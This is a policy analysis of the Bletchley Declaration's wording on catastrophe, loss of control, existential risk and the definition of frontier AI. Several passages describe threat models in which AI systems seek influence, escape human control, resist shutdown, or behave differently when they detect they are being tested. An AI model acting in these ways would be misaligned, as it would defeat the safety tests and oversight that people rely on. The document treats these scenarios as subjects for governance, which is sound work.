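There were good reasons to omit a definition. The International Law Commission decided against attaching a list of hazardous activities to its articles, partly because the list would probably be incomplete and "could become quickly dated" as technology changed. That objection is at least as strong for AI. A numerical threshold also matters most when duties depend on it. A large developer in California faces a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for failing to report a qualifying incident, so it needs to know which incidents qualify. The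 Declaration imposes no penalties, and negotiating a death toll could have used up much of the time the British had.

The signatories do assign a special responsibility to the developers of "potentially harmful" systems, but they do not name even a rough scale of harm, so each company and government applies its own standard. A shared scale would have allowed a company to judge which test results ought to stop a release, and other governments to challenge its judgement.

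### An invented cyberattack

Suppose a cyberattack on a region's hospitals and ports kills 20 people and destroys property worth 2 billion dollars. A frontier model plays a material part in the attack, and its developer could have foreseen the risk.

Under California's definition, 20 deaths are too few, assuming no more than 30 other people were seriously injured. But the damage is twice the financial threshold, and only one of the two thresholds has to be met. The case therefore meets the definition if the model carried out the attack without meaningful human oversight. The harm is then a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days. Under New York's 2026 text, the developer would have 72 hours.

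Now suppose a criminal gang directed the same model at every step, causing the same deaths and damage. The attack had human oversight and involved no weapon on the list, and the model followed its user's instructions, so the case falls outside the definition unless the model also evaded its developer's control. It would also fall outside if 1.2 billion of the 2 billion dollars was a drop in the share prices of the companies attacked, because only 800 million dollars of property damage would remain.

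New York's first RAISE Act gives the same results for the autonomous attack and the gang's attack. The damage exceeds its threshold as well, and it too requires that the model act without meaningful human intervention and that its conduct would be a sufficiently serious crime if a person did it. The result for the share prices is less certain, since the Act covers "damages to rights in money or property" and does not mention share prices.

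An official applying the Declaration to the same case could say with confidence only that the harm was serious. One signatory could call it catastrophic for the region while another reserved that word for millions of deaths, and both would be consistent with the text. In California, the answer depends on whether a gang or the model itself directed the attack. Under the Declaration this would make no difference, because the text covers both deliberate and unintentional harm.

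## Loss of control and the missing existential language

Between October and publication, the negotiators rewrote the sentence on control far more heavily than the sentence on catastrophe. The draft that Milligan and Deutsch saw described problems of control as those "where AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The version the UK government published refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". A government could accept the published wording without believing that an AI system might ever seek power for itself.

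### What the negotiators took out

| Excerpts from October | Declaration |
|---|---|
| "The most significant of these risks arise from" | "Substantial risks may arise from" |
| "potential intentional misuse or issues of control" | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" |
| Systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "relating to alignment with human intent" |
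| "not fully understood" | "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" |

The draft clause describes an AI system that seeks more influence for itself, and people lose control as a result. The published sentence refers only to "issues", with no mention of an AI system acting or people losing anything. The word could equally describe a struggle for power or a software fault.

The negotiators still named control, alongside misuse, as a source of risk. They also used the word "alignment", researchers' term for making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want, which doesn't appear in the surviving excerpts of the draft. The draft clause described what an uncontrolled system might do, while the published clause points to a cause, a mismatch between the system and human intent. A safety researcher can read all of the deleted idea into the published clause.

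Other readers can take the Declaration's phrase to mean much less. In its background paper for the summit, the UK government counted medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients among the "misaligned" systems already in use, and treated discrimination by a biased model as a kind of alignment problem. A biased recruitment tool would therefore fit the phrase, even though the tool does not seek influence and its owner can switch it off at any time.

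Adding the word "unintended" also narrowed the sentence. According to the background paper, an AI system might try to reduce human control either because it has developed goals that nobody intended or because a bad actor has told it to. A terrorist group might, for example, order a system to preserve itself at any cost. The draft's definition of control problems covered both cases. In the Declaration, the terrorists' system counts as intentional misuse, and only the accidental case remains a problem of control. The change may have been meant only to make the two categories match the "deliberate or unintentional" harm in the sentence on catastrophe.

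The opening words changed as well. The earlier wording, "The most significant of these risks arise", stated as fact that misuse and control ranked above every other risk at the frontier. The new wording, "Substantial risks may arise", drops the ranking and presents the risks only as possible. It also weakens the claim about misuse, which few governments can have disputed, so whoever made the change was probably not thinking of control alone. A government more worried about disinformation would have had reason to object to the ranking, and so would a careful editor, because "most significant" now described the models' capabilities three sentences later.

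The only change that makes the passage more worrying is the addition of the words "hard to predict". They may already have been in the draft, since the reporters' quotation stops just before the point where they would appear.

Control appears once more in the Declaration, in paragraph 7, where the signatories encourage openness about plans to limit harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". The surviving excerpt of that sentence also ends before this phrase.

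### A clause from a British paper

The deleted clause was probably British. The background paper that the UK government released in the last week of October says some experts fear that future systems will "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control", and the clause has the same ten words in a row. A match that long is unlikely to be chance, so probably either one team copied from the other or the same officials worked on both texts.

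The paper qualifies those words in ways the draft excerpt does not. It attributes the fear to "some experts", adds that "this is contested", and carries a notice that it does not represent government policy. The British were thus still willing to publish the idea around the time negotiators were due to settle the Declaration. But a government commits itself to very little by reporting what some experts fear, while the draft would have had 28 governments and the EU state the same idea as their own view.

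The claim may therefore have been deleted because another delegation refused to endorse it, or because a British official noticed that the draft presented it as fact, although the government's own paper called it contested.

### The statements of 2023, from strongest to weakest

Loss of control and existential risk overlap, but neither requires the other. An AI system could escape control and do limited damage. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) also describes routes to an existential catastrophe in which no AI system seeks power. In one, a single company's model comes to run many essential systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. In another, people hand over so much to AI that they cannot take it back. The Declaration could therefore have included either the deleted clause or a mention of existential risk without the other, but it includes neither.

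Other statements that year went further. The table orders them by the strength of their claims about the worst case. Its last column shows which of the words "existential", "extinction" and "humanity" appear in each passage.

| Statement | Date in 2023 | Claim about the worst case | Words used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' statement on extinction | 30 May | Reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority | extinction |
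| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Released 31 October | AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades" | existential, humanity |
| Sunak's speech | 26 October | Humanity could lose control completely in extreme and unlikely cases; experts warn of extinction | extinction, humanity |
| Annex A | 25 October | There is "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat | existential |
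| Summary of the roundtable on control | 1 November | The same, but current models pose no existential risk | existential |
| Background paper | Late October | Many experts fear that loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic" | none |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | none |

The statement on extinction is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The sentence treats the risk of extinction as real, without a "may", and ranks it with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not specify how extinction might happen, so people who feared engineered viruses and people who feared runaway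 machines could both sign it.

The International Dialogues statement uses a less extreme word but gives a fuller argument. Scientists from China, the United States, Britain and elsewhere drew it up in October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the text and lists its 19 signatories. They warned of "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether" and also feared that well-behaved systems could disempower existing institutions. The Chinese version is slightly stronger. It uses a word that readers would normally take as "will" where the English says that AI "may pose" an existential risk.

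The scientists' statement does not contain the word "extinction". But *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), from FAR AI, which ran the event, lists human extinction among the outcomes the meeting was meant to help prevent.

Sunak ranks below the scientists because he repeated their strongest claim and then played it down. Some of the press covered only the claim. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported the sentence on extinction as if it were his own, and Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested the nickname "Dr Doom".

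The Government Office for Science produced Annex A after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September. Its staff concluded that they did not know enough to rule out an existential threat from future systems, though many experts thought it highly unlikely. Such a threat would require a system to gain control of something with great power over people's lives, such as weapons or finance, then overcome countermeasures and avoid being switched off.

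The same conclusion reappeared on the day of the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects summaries of that day's roundtables, including one on loss of control chaired by Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister. That roundtable's summary repeats Annex A's sentence on existential threat, adding only the word "currently". British officials had evidently supplied the wording, so the summary is weak evidence that the participants had reached that view by themselves. But it also makes a bolder suggestion, not found in Annex A's sentence, that governments might consider "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier AI development.

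The two texts differ in strength partly because of how they were signed. Experts who disagreed with the sentence on extinction could decline to sign it, and the Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. At Bletchley, the hosts wanted every government present to accept the same text. If the extinction statement had required the same agreement among companies, Meta's reluctance might have blocked it.

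### What the press made of it

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and, in a separate sentence, that problems of control could give rise to substantial risks. The declaration does not acknowledge an existential risk, because it does not state that such harm could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nor does it state that a loss of control could be catastrophic. A reader can draw that conclusion by combining the two sentences, but a government could treat them as separate claims without contradicting the text.

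The mistake is understandable. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), like other coverage, added "humanity" to the sentence on catastrophe, and many readers will take harm to humanity to mean extinction. The roundtable summary does use the word "existential", and it is easy to confuse with the Declaration because the same government published both on the same day about the same event.

British officials did not overstate the result in this way. In its press release, the UK government claimed only "a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks". The Institute of Export & International Trade quoted Sunak after the first day as saying that the leading AI powers had agreed on "the urgency behind understanding the risks of AI". He connected this with "the long-term future of our children and grandchildren", a phrase that could hint at survival but doesn't state that survival is in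 danger.

### Why the existential language is missing

The British may never have asked for existential language. The excerpts from the October draft contain neither "extinction" nor "existential". The reporters built their story around "catastrophic harm", so they would almost certainly have quoted either word if the draft had contained it. Earlier drafts could have been different, but nobody has published one.

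Sunak mentioned extinction in a speech that he controlled, where he could immediately reassure his listeners. The government also used the word "existential" in Annex A and the roundtable summaries, but it labelled these documents as not being government policy. British officials were willing to discuss the idea, but they seem to have kept it out of documents that would commit the state.

It is also possible that other governments refused the word "existential". The hosts needed agreement from 28 other parties, and the removal of the clause on influence shows that the language on control became milder in the last weeks. The word then appeared in a summary that needed no government's consent. This is equally consistent with other governments having refused the word and with the British never having proposed it for the Declaration.

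No government is on record as refusing existential language, and the little known about the largest parties doesn't suggest that they objected. The European Commission wanted attention to advanced systems' ability to "lose control", which is a reason to strengthen the wording on control. Prominent Chinese scientists had accepted "existential risk" in their own language. One of the 19 signatories, Yi Zeng, chaired a roundtable at the summit, and another, HongJiang Zhang, chaired the Beijing Academy of AI, where Clifford's team had heard about Chinese thinking on risk. But the scientists signed as individuals, and in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, Meyer (2023) thought their position might indicate where Chinese policy was heading but noted that it was not yet the official line.

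A third possibility is that officials considered the evidence too weak. The background paper calls a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". A system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite countermeasures. The paper cites laboratory examples of systems pursuing goals that nobody intended as evidence of the disposition, and it reports early signs of the ability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of an opinionated language model, and many later shared its opinion. Other models could keep up a lie in simple games of deception. No model could yet copy itself and survive on the internet unaided. This evidence was a reasonable basis for research but fell far short of showing that AI could destroy humanity.

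Doubts about evidence do not fully explain the absence of "existential", since the signatories accepted that there was "potential" for catastrophic harm even though much of that was also disputed. One difference is that catastrophe had familiar examples that involve no runaway system, such as engineered pathogens and attacks on power grids. Another is that saying there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" a threat only admits ignorance, while saying there is potential for extinction would have been a positive claim, which Annex A does not make.

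The British most likely left out the word "existential" from the start, perhaps because they doubted the evidence or expected objections. If so, no other government had to reject it. That explanation cannot account for the clause on influence, which was in a draft for all the participants. Either another government resisted the clause or the British had second thoughts.

### Was the wording a gain or an evasion?

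The published sentence has the advantage of mentioning control. Meyer, writing on the day, highlighted the reference to "alignment with human intent" and called the Declaration a promising start on a subject that very few people had seen as a serious threat before 2023. After Bletchley, an official seeking money for research on controlling AI could cite the published text, which the US, China and the EU had all accepted, but not the October draft.

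The opposite view is that the signatories mentioned loss of control but left out the danger. Many safety researchers worry about loss of control because a system might resist correction. The Declaration does not mention this possibility or switching systems off. The scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for red lines, with immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, "including all copies". Meyer, citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures than the Declaration's.

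The omission matters in practice because the signatories, in paragraph 7, rely on developers to test and evaluate their models. Suppose a company tests a model for a month and it follows every instruction. That is fair evidence of safety if the worst to fear is an ordinary fault, but it proves very little if the model seeks influence and can tell when it is being tested. Annex A lists among the most worrying capabilities a model's awareness of its situation, which might lead it to behave differently in training and in use. If the Declaration had included the clause on influence, governments would have had a reason to ask whether developers' tests could detect such behaviour.

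Defenders can answer that the clause would have had 28 governments endorse a claim that many experts disputed, which might have led some governments not to sign or discredited the rest of the text. The published wording does not exclude a system that seeks influence, and the signatories also called the models' capabilities "hard to predict", so a government that wants to prepare for such a system can cite the text in support. Critics can reply that a government that would rather not prepare can also claim to be following the text, by repairing a few biased programs and reporting progress on alignment.

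Other critics thought the summit had already paid too much attention to extreme risks. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, complained that debate about governing AI had "shifted sharply toward existential or catastrophic risk" since the release of ChatGPT, partly under the influence of American technology companies. Participants in another of the summit's roundtables applied the word "existential" to AI's known risks to society, which the roundtable's summary described as already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". People who held that view would have seen a stronger sentence on runaway systems as a further distraction.

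The more favourable verdict on the control sentence is right about diplomacy, and the harsher one is right about content. The British obtained worldwide acceptance of control as a subject by dropping the reason it is more alarming than other technical faults. Their own officials did not give up that reason. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of future risks from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". His phrase is much closer to the clause the negotiators deleted than to the one they published.

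## What "frontier AI" covered and left out

The signatories applied their warnings about control and catastrophe only to "frontier" AI. The scope of those warnings therefore depends on the definition in the first sentence of paragraph 4, which includes no numbers or model names.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "frontier AI" is older than the summit. *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), a post on the blog Making Science Public, traced it to 2018 and found several of the earliest uses in Chinese sources. In March 2018, for instance, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" then meant leading-edge research and did not suggest danger.

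The term "frontier AI" became associated with danger in July 2023, when Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it in *Frontier AI Regulation* for "highly capable foundation models" that might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The dangers included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and escaping human control by deception. They did not think any broadly capable model had reached that level yet, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. The law firm Bristows, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, judged that much of the summit's focus drew on their work.

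On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), defines frontier models by capability alone, as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every existing model, yet the Forum admitted only organisations that already developed and deployed frontier models.

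The British government used both approaches within a month. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. Officials explained the new name with a definition based on danger, which they borrowed from a blog post by Anderljung and two of his co-authors. But in its introduction to the summit, dated to 26 September by Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, the government defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models", much as the companies had.

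| Definition | Is danger part of it? | Narrow AI | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Yes | Excluded | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | No | Excluded | Must exceed the most advanced existing models |
| UK introduction to the summit, September 2023 | No | Outside the definition, but sometimes within the summit's scope | Must match or exceed today's most advanced models |
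| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Only for narrow AI | "Relevant" systems included | Must match or exceed today's most advanced models |

It is unclear why officials switched, but the new definition was easier to negotiate because a government could agree that a model was advanced without conceding that it was dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged a practical problem with including danger in the definition, which is that someone has to judge how dangerous a model is before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. For that reason, some of them would have preferred to define frontier AI as development that pushes at the limits of capability.

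### What a model has to be

The Declaration requires a frontier model to be "highly capable", general in purpose and at least as capable as today's best models. The phrase "highly capable" adds little, since a general-purpose model that equals the best available will be highly capable anyway.

In its background paper, the UK government excluded AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the image generator DALL·E 3 from frontier AI because none of them can do as wide a variety of tasks as a large language model. The paper refers to models that "can perform" such tasks, while the Declaration uses "could perform", which also covers a model that nobody has yet adapted to a task or tested on it.

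The Declaration's definition of frontier AI also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones. They described an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. They reasoned that the harm from such a tool is intended or at least foreseeable, so targeted laws would deal with it better. The same tool could well count as frontier AI under the Declaration.

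The clause on narrow AI covers "relevant" systems without specifying what they must be relevant to. It is also unclear whether these systems must match today's most advanced models. The words on narrow AI stand between dashes, so that requirement may apply only to the general-purpose models mentioned before them. In that case, a ten-year-old face-recognition program that leads the police to the wrong people would qualify as frontier AI, although it is far less advanced than today's best models. If the requirement applies to narrow AI too, the program is excluded, but a drug-discovery system could qualify only if it were compared with the best systems in its own field, because it can't match a language model's range of skills. That comparison is sensible, but the declaration's wording doesn't provide for it.

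The Declaration also does not specify whether a general model must match all of the leading models' capabilities or only some of them to count as frontier AI. A new model might equal the best at biology but be mediocre at law and translation. For the risk of engineered pathogens, its skill at biology would matter far more than its average performance.

### What changed after the October draft

The October draft that Milligan and Deutsch quoted already placed risks at the "'frontier' of general-purpose AI" and, "in some cases", in narrow systems too, so the clause on narrow AI was not a late concession. The UK government's introduction to the summit used almost the same words, so the British had raised narrow systems themselves.

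But the negotiators moved the clause on narrow systems. The draft listed these systems as a source of risk separate from the frontier, while the version the UK government published refers to the frontier "of AI" and includes them in its definition. This widened the term wherever it appears later in the text. Paragraph 7, for example, places a special responsibility for safety on developers of "frontier AI capabilities", who can now include a small firm that makes software for designing proteins. The draft excerpt on developers uses the same phrase, but under the draft such a firm could have argued that its product was not at the frontier of general-purpose AI.

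The phrase "in some cases" became "relevant", which is no clearer. A drafter may simply have wanted one sentence defining the term instead of two loosely joined ideas.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and in 2026

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most advanced model behind ChatGPT that year. On 1 November it met every part of the definition. It was highly capable, it could write software, translate and answer questions in many fields, and it was one of the most advanced models, which were the definition's standard for comparison.

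Three years later, which models count as "frontier AI" depends on what "today" means. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Capabilities Index. It gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and OpenAI's new flagship model a score of 167 in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

If "today" means the date of the Declaration, the standard stays at about 125.8. GPT-4 is still frontier AI, and so is every general-purpose model at least as capable. The category can only grow as new models are released, and by now it would include many that nobody in the industry would call frontier models.

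If "today" moves with the calendar, GPT-4 is more than 41 points short and no longer qualifies, because competitors and its own maker have built better models. GPT-4 itself doesn't have to change for this to happen. A person who could misuse it in 2023 could misuse an identical copy in 2026, and a fault that went unnoticed in 2023 would still be in that copy.

The one good reason for an old model to leave the category might be that society's defences have improved. Banks might have repaired the software flaws that the model can find, or laboratories might screen orders for dangerous DNA more carefully. Anderljung and colleagues called frontier AI "a dynamic category" partly because defences can improve in this way. But the Declaration compares models only with other models, so GPT-4 would have left the category on the same day even if no defence had improved.

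The wording supports both a fixed and a moving standard. In a dated document, "today" normally means the date at the top, and "exceed" makes most sense against a fixed standard, because under a moving one a new model stops exceeding the best once it becomes the best itself. But a frontier moves by nature, and the British background paper treated its list of frontier models as current and subject to change. Most people in the field also use the term in the moving sense. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, recommends it for the most advanced models "at a given moment in time", but warns that governance should not focus on those models alone.

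The difference would matter most for a model between the two scores. Suppose a company releases a model in 2026 that scores 140 and that anyone can download. The model is considerably more capable than anything the governments had seen when they wrote of catastrophic harm. Its developer has the special responsibility described in paragraph 7 if the standard is fixed, but can reply that the model is well behind the frontier if the standard moves. The Government Office for Science foresaw such models in Annex A, where it expected that open-source models would almost certainly improve behind the frontier.

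### Numbers instead of a comparison

Other governments in the same period used computing power to decide which models to monitor. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Declaration, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations (calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The United States thus already had a numerical threshold for one kind of narrow AI when it agreed to the Declaration, which used only the word "relevant" to specify which narrow AI it covered. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

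European negotiators reached political agreement on the EU's AI Act on 8 December 2023. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so falls under stricter duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Other criteria include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) and the number of business users, according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024).

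A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds the European threshold but not the American one, and a lawyer can establish both facts without testing the model. Neither result changes when a competitor releases something better. The developer can also work out before training starts whether the rules will apply. That is impossible under the Declaration, because nobody knows in advance how a model will compare with the best models of its time.

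Fixed computing thresholds also go out of date. Developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year, and a model below the threshold may become as dangerous as those legislators meant to cover. American export controls had a similar problem in the 1990s. Officials defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of definitions in the field, they had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

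Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold and suggested lowering it by a formula as training methods improved. They also considered having regulators apply the rules to every model expected to surpass the most capable one that tests had shown to be safe. This would have dealt with GPT-4's case, because an untested model would stay under the rules however far it fell behind its competitors. But one model rarely surpasses another in every respect. A model trained with less computing power but on better data might have an ability that the safe one lacks.

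### The definition after Bletchley

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, removed one of the doubts about timing. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), an account of the meeting by the law firm Freshfields, gives a definition in which frontier AI must match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced AI models". Without "today's", the definition is not tied to a date, and the natural reading is that the standard rises as models improve, which would exclude GPT-4.

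Another change widens the definition, and a further one narrows it. The definition covers "models or systems", so it can include a model together with the tools that let it search the web or run programs. A model that falls short of the frontier by itself might reach it with good tools. But the definition does not mention narrow AI, which would exclude the drug-discovery system again.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes models at the frontier of "general-purpose or specialized domains", as well as robots and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. The definition has no fixed threshold for computing power, and its boundary moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions people give a system. The paper's co-leads were the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, and Seán Ó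 hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It does not represent any country's position, but it shows that specialists from China and Europe still found a definition by capability workable three years after Bletchley.

### What the narrow scope did for the bargain

In 2023 the Declaration's most serious warnings applied to very few organisations. Asked whether the government was discouraging start-ups, Clifford cited this narrow scope as reassurance, saying that frontier AI was "being built by a small number of companies with access to enormous resources". The background paper's three example products, ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, all came from American companies.

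For most of the signatories, agreeing that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe placed no burden on their own industry. Chile and Rwanda could agree that developers had a special responsibility without having any developers it applied to. China's position may have been similar. If its companies were as far behind as Clifford believed, few of their models would have matched the best available that November. The United States had the most at stake, but its executive order already placed greater demands on its companies than the Declaration did.

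Paragraph 3 of the declaration mentions bias, privacy and other present harms, but the declaration sets out no programme of work on them, since the agenda and research network later in the text concern frontier AI.

### The case against the term

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, urged readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, connects the word with land grabs and gold rushes in American history, when the idea of open territory gave people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". This is a fair warning about how companies may use the metaphor, but it is a weaker criticism of the Declaration, which uses the word to introduce a passage about risk. Giving the same models another label would also answer the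 objection without changing any government's duties.

Jack Stilgoe, an academic who took part in the summit, made the more political complaint in October 2023 that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He also wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", which is doubtful. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the first proper definition he could find was in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Only four of that paper's 24 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and three more worked at Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Stilgoe's wider point about industry influence is better supported, because the main comparison in the Declaration's definition is closer to the one the four companies published in July than to the paper's.

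The most damaging criticism is that capability is a poor guide to harm. Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor quoted by Making Science Public, pointed to inaccurate and prejudiced systems already in use in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. Such systems can ruin someone's life without being advanced. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, went further and called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron. He argued that harm comes from how a model interacts with people, other technology and its surroundings, so testing the model alone cannot establish that it is safe.

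Defenders of the narrow scope can argue that it made agreement possible. Governments had already endorsed fairness, privacy and transparency in AI in earlier texts such as the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and another declaration on those subjects would have added little. Frontier risk was new, and confining the alarming language to a handful of models made the declaration easier to sign. This argument is plausible but rests on inference, because nobody is known to have tried to get China, the United States and the 27 other parties to accept equally grave words about hiring software or police cameras.

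The reply also explains the sentence on catastrophe better than it explains the agenda. Governments agreed in paragraph 3 that dealing with bias was urgent, so they could presumably have agreed to study it together. Araujo and colleagues offer a better defence of the division, arguing that existing agencies are better placed to handle AI in their own sectors, while the most advanced models change so fast that governments need a dedicated body to keep up. A health regulator can examine a diagnostic program, and a labour regulator can examine hiring software. But a general-purpose model that has fallen behind the frontier belongs to no sector, and the Declaration no longer covers it either if the standard for "frontier" rises as models improve.

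## How risk was paired with opportunity

The Bletchley Declaration runs for 436 words before its sentence on catastrophic harm. It opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and gives two paragraphs to benefits, including progress towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, a set of targets for 2030. The next paragraph covers present harms, and the one after that covers frontier AI. The last paragraph returns to the technology's "transformative positive potential".

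### Counting the words

| Main subject | Paragraphs | Words | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI | 1 and 2 | 211 | 19% |
| Present harms | 3 | 106 | 9% |
| Frontier risk | 4 | 181 | 16% |
| Cooperation and regulation | 5 | 184 | 16% |
| Who should take part; developing countries | 6 | 89 | 8% |
| Developers' duties, agenda and research on frontier safety | 7 to 9 | 285 | 25% |
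| Future dialogue | 10 | 79 | 7% |

These figures come from a hand count of the 1,135 words in the UK government's published text. The count treats each hyphenated word as one word, excludes the country list and closing notes, and assigns each paragraph entirely to its main subject, even if it mentions others.

By this method, benefits take up a little more of the text than the description of frontier risk, and twice as much as present harms. The sentence on catastrophe is little more than a third as long as the 60-word sentence on developing countries in paragraph 6. However, the totals depend on how passages are sorted. The sentence on developing countries and the 33-word sentence on "pro-innovation" regulation in paragraph 5 also favour opportunity, and adding them brings benefits to 304 words, or 27%. Paragraphs 7 to 9 are mostly about making frontier models safe, and adding them brings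 frontier risk to 466 words, or 41%, the largest share of the text.

### Safety as a means to the benefits

The signatories mostly present safety as a condition for enjoying the benefits of AI. In paragraph 1 they introduce the need for safe AI with the words "To realise this", where "this" is AI's potential to improve people's lives. In paragraph 10 they justify research on frontier safety in the same way. British ministers used the same argument, and Donelan added the word "only" to it in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, when she told delegates that the Declaration affirmed the need to address the risks "as the only way to safely unlock extraordinary opportunities".

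The argument leaves out cases where safety and benefit conflict. Suppose a new model could speed up drug research, and a government wants six more months of safety tests before its release. Patients would lose six months of whatever the model might have contributed. An official who wanted the delay could cite paragraph 7, on safety testing, while a colleague who opposed it could cite paragraph 5, which recommends regulation that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Taken literally, that wording would mean that a government should seek the greatest benefit and only consider the risks. The Declaration does not establish which paragraph should prevail.

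The October draft already paired risk with opportunity. Milligan and Deutsch reported that it highlighted AI's "transformative opportunities", particularly in health, education, science and clean energy. So no government can have forced the theme into the text in the last two weeks, though one may have asked for it in September.

The sentence on how to develop AI changed after 16 October. In the draft, AI "must be" developed "for the common good" in a way that was "human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible". The Declaration weakened the obligation by replacing "must" with "should", and made safety slightly more prominent by moving "safe" from the list of adjectives into its own phrase, "in a manner that is safe". It also replaced "the common good" with "the good of all".

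### Words borrowed from the G20

Much of the language pairing risk with opportunity was already in the declaration that G20 leaders adopted in New Delhi in September 2023. Its paragraph on AI, number 61, closely matches the Bletchley text in the version published by the University of Toronto's G20 Research Group. Diplomats call such wording "agreed language" because governments that have accepted it once can reuse it without reopening the argument.

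| Subject | G20, September 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Members "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" | Countries "should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" |
| Aim of regulation | "maximizes the benefits and takes into account the risks" | "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks" |
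| Present harms | Eleven concerns, from human rights to data protection, that "must be addressed" | The same eleven in the same order, with "bias mitigation" for "biases" |
| Purpose | "Responsibly for Good and for All" (in the heading) | "responsibly for good and for all" |

Somebody must have copied the list, because eleven items would not appear in the same order by coincidence. The EU and 15 of the 28 states at Bletchley belonged to the G20 and had accepted this wording less than two months earlier. The other 13 states, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were not members.

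The Bletchley Declaration changed the G20 wording it borrowed. The G20 leaders promised to pursue pro-innovation regulation, whereas the Bletchley signatories only recognised that countries should consider its importance. They also added "proportionate", which means that rules should be no heavier than the risk requires. A government with strict rules could accept the Bletchley sentence more easily than the G20 one, because agreeing to consider the importance of an approach does not oblige a government to adopt it.

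The Bletchley Declaration ends its list of present harms by calling these issues "critically important" and affirming "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". The next paragraph calls it "especially urgent" to deepen understanding of frontier risks and of possible responses. The signatories were readier to call for action on bias and privacy, which governments had discussed for years, than on frontier risks, which they were still trying to understand.

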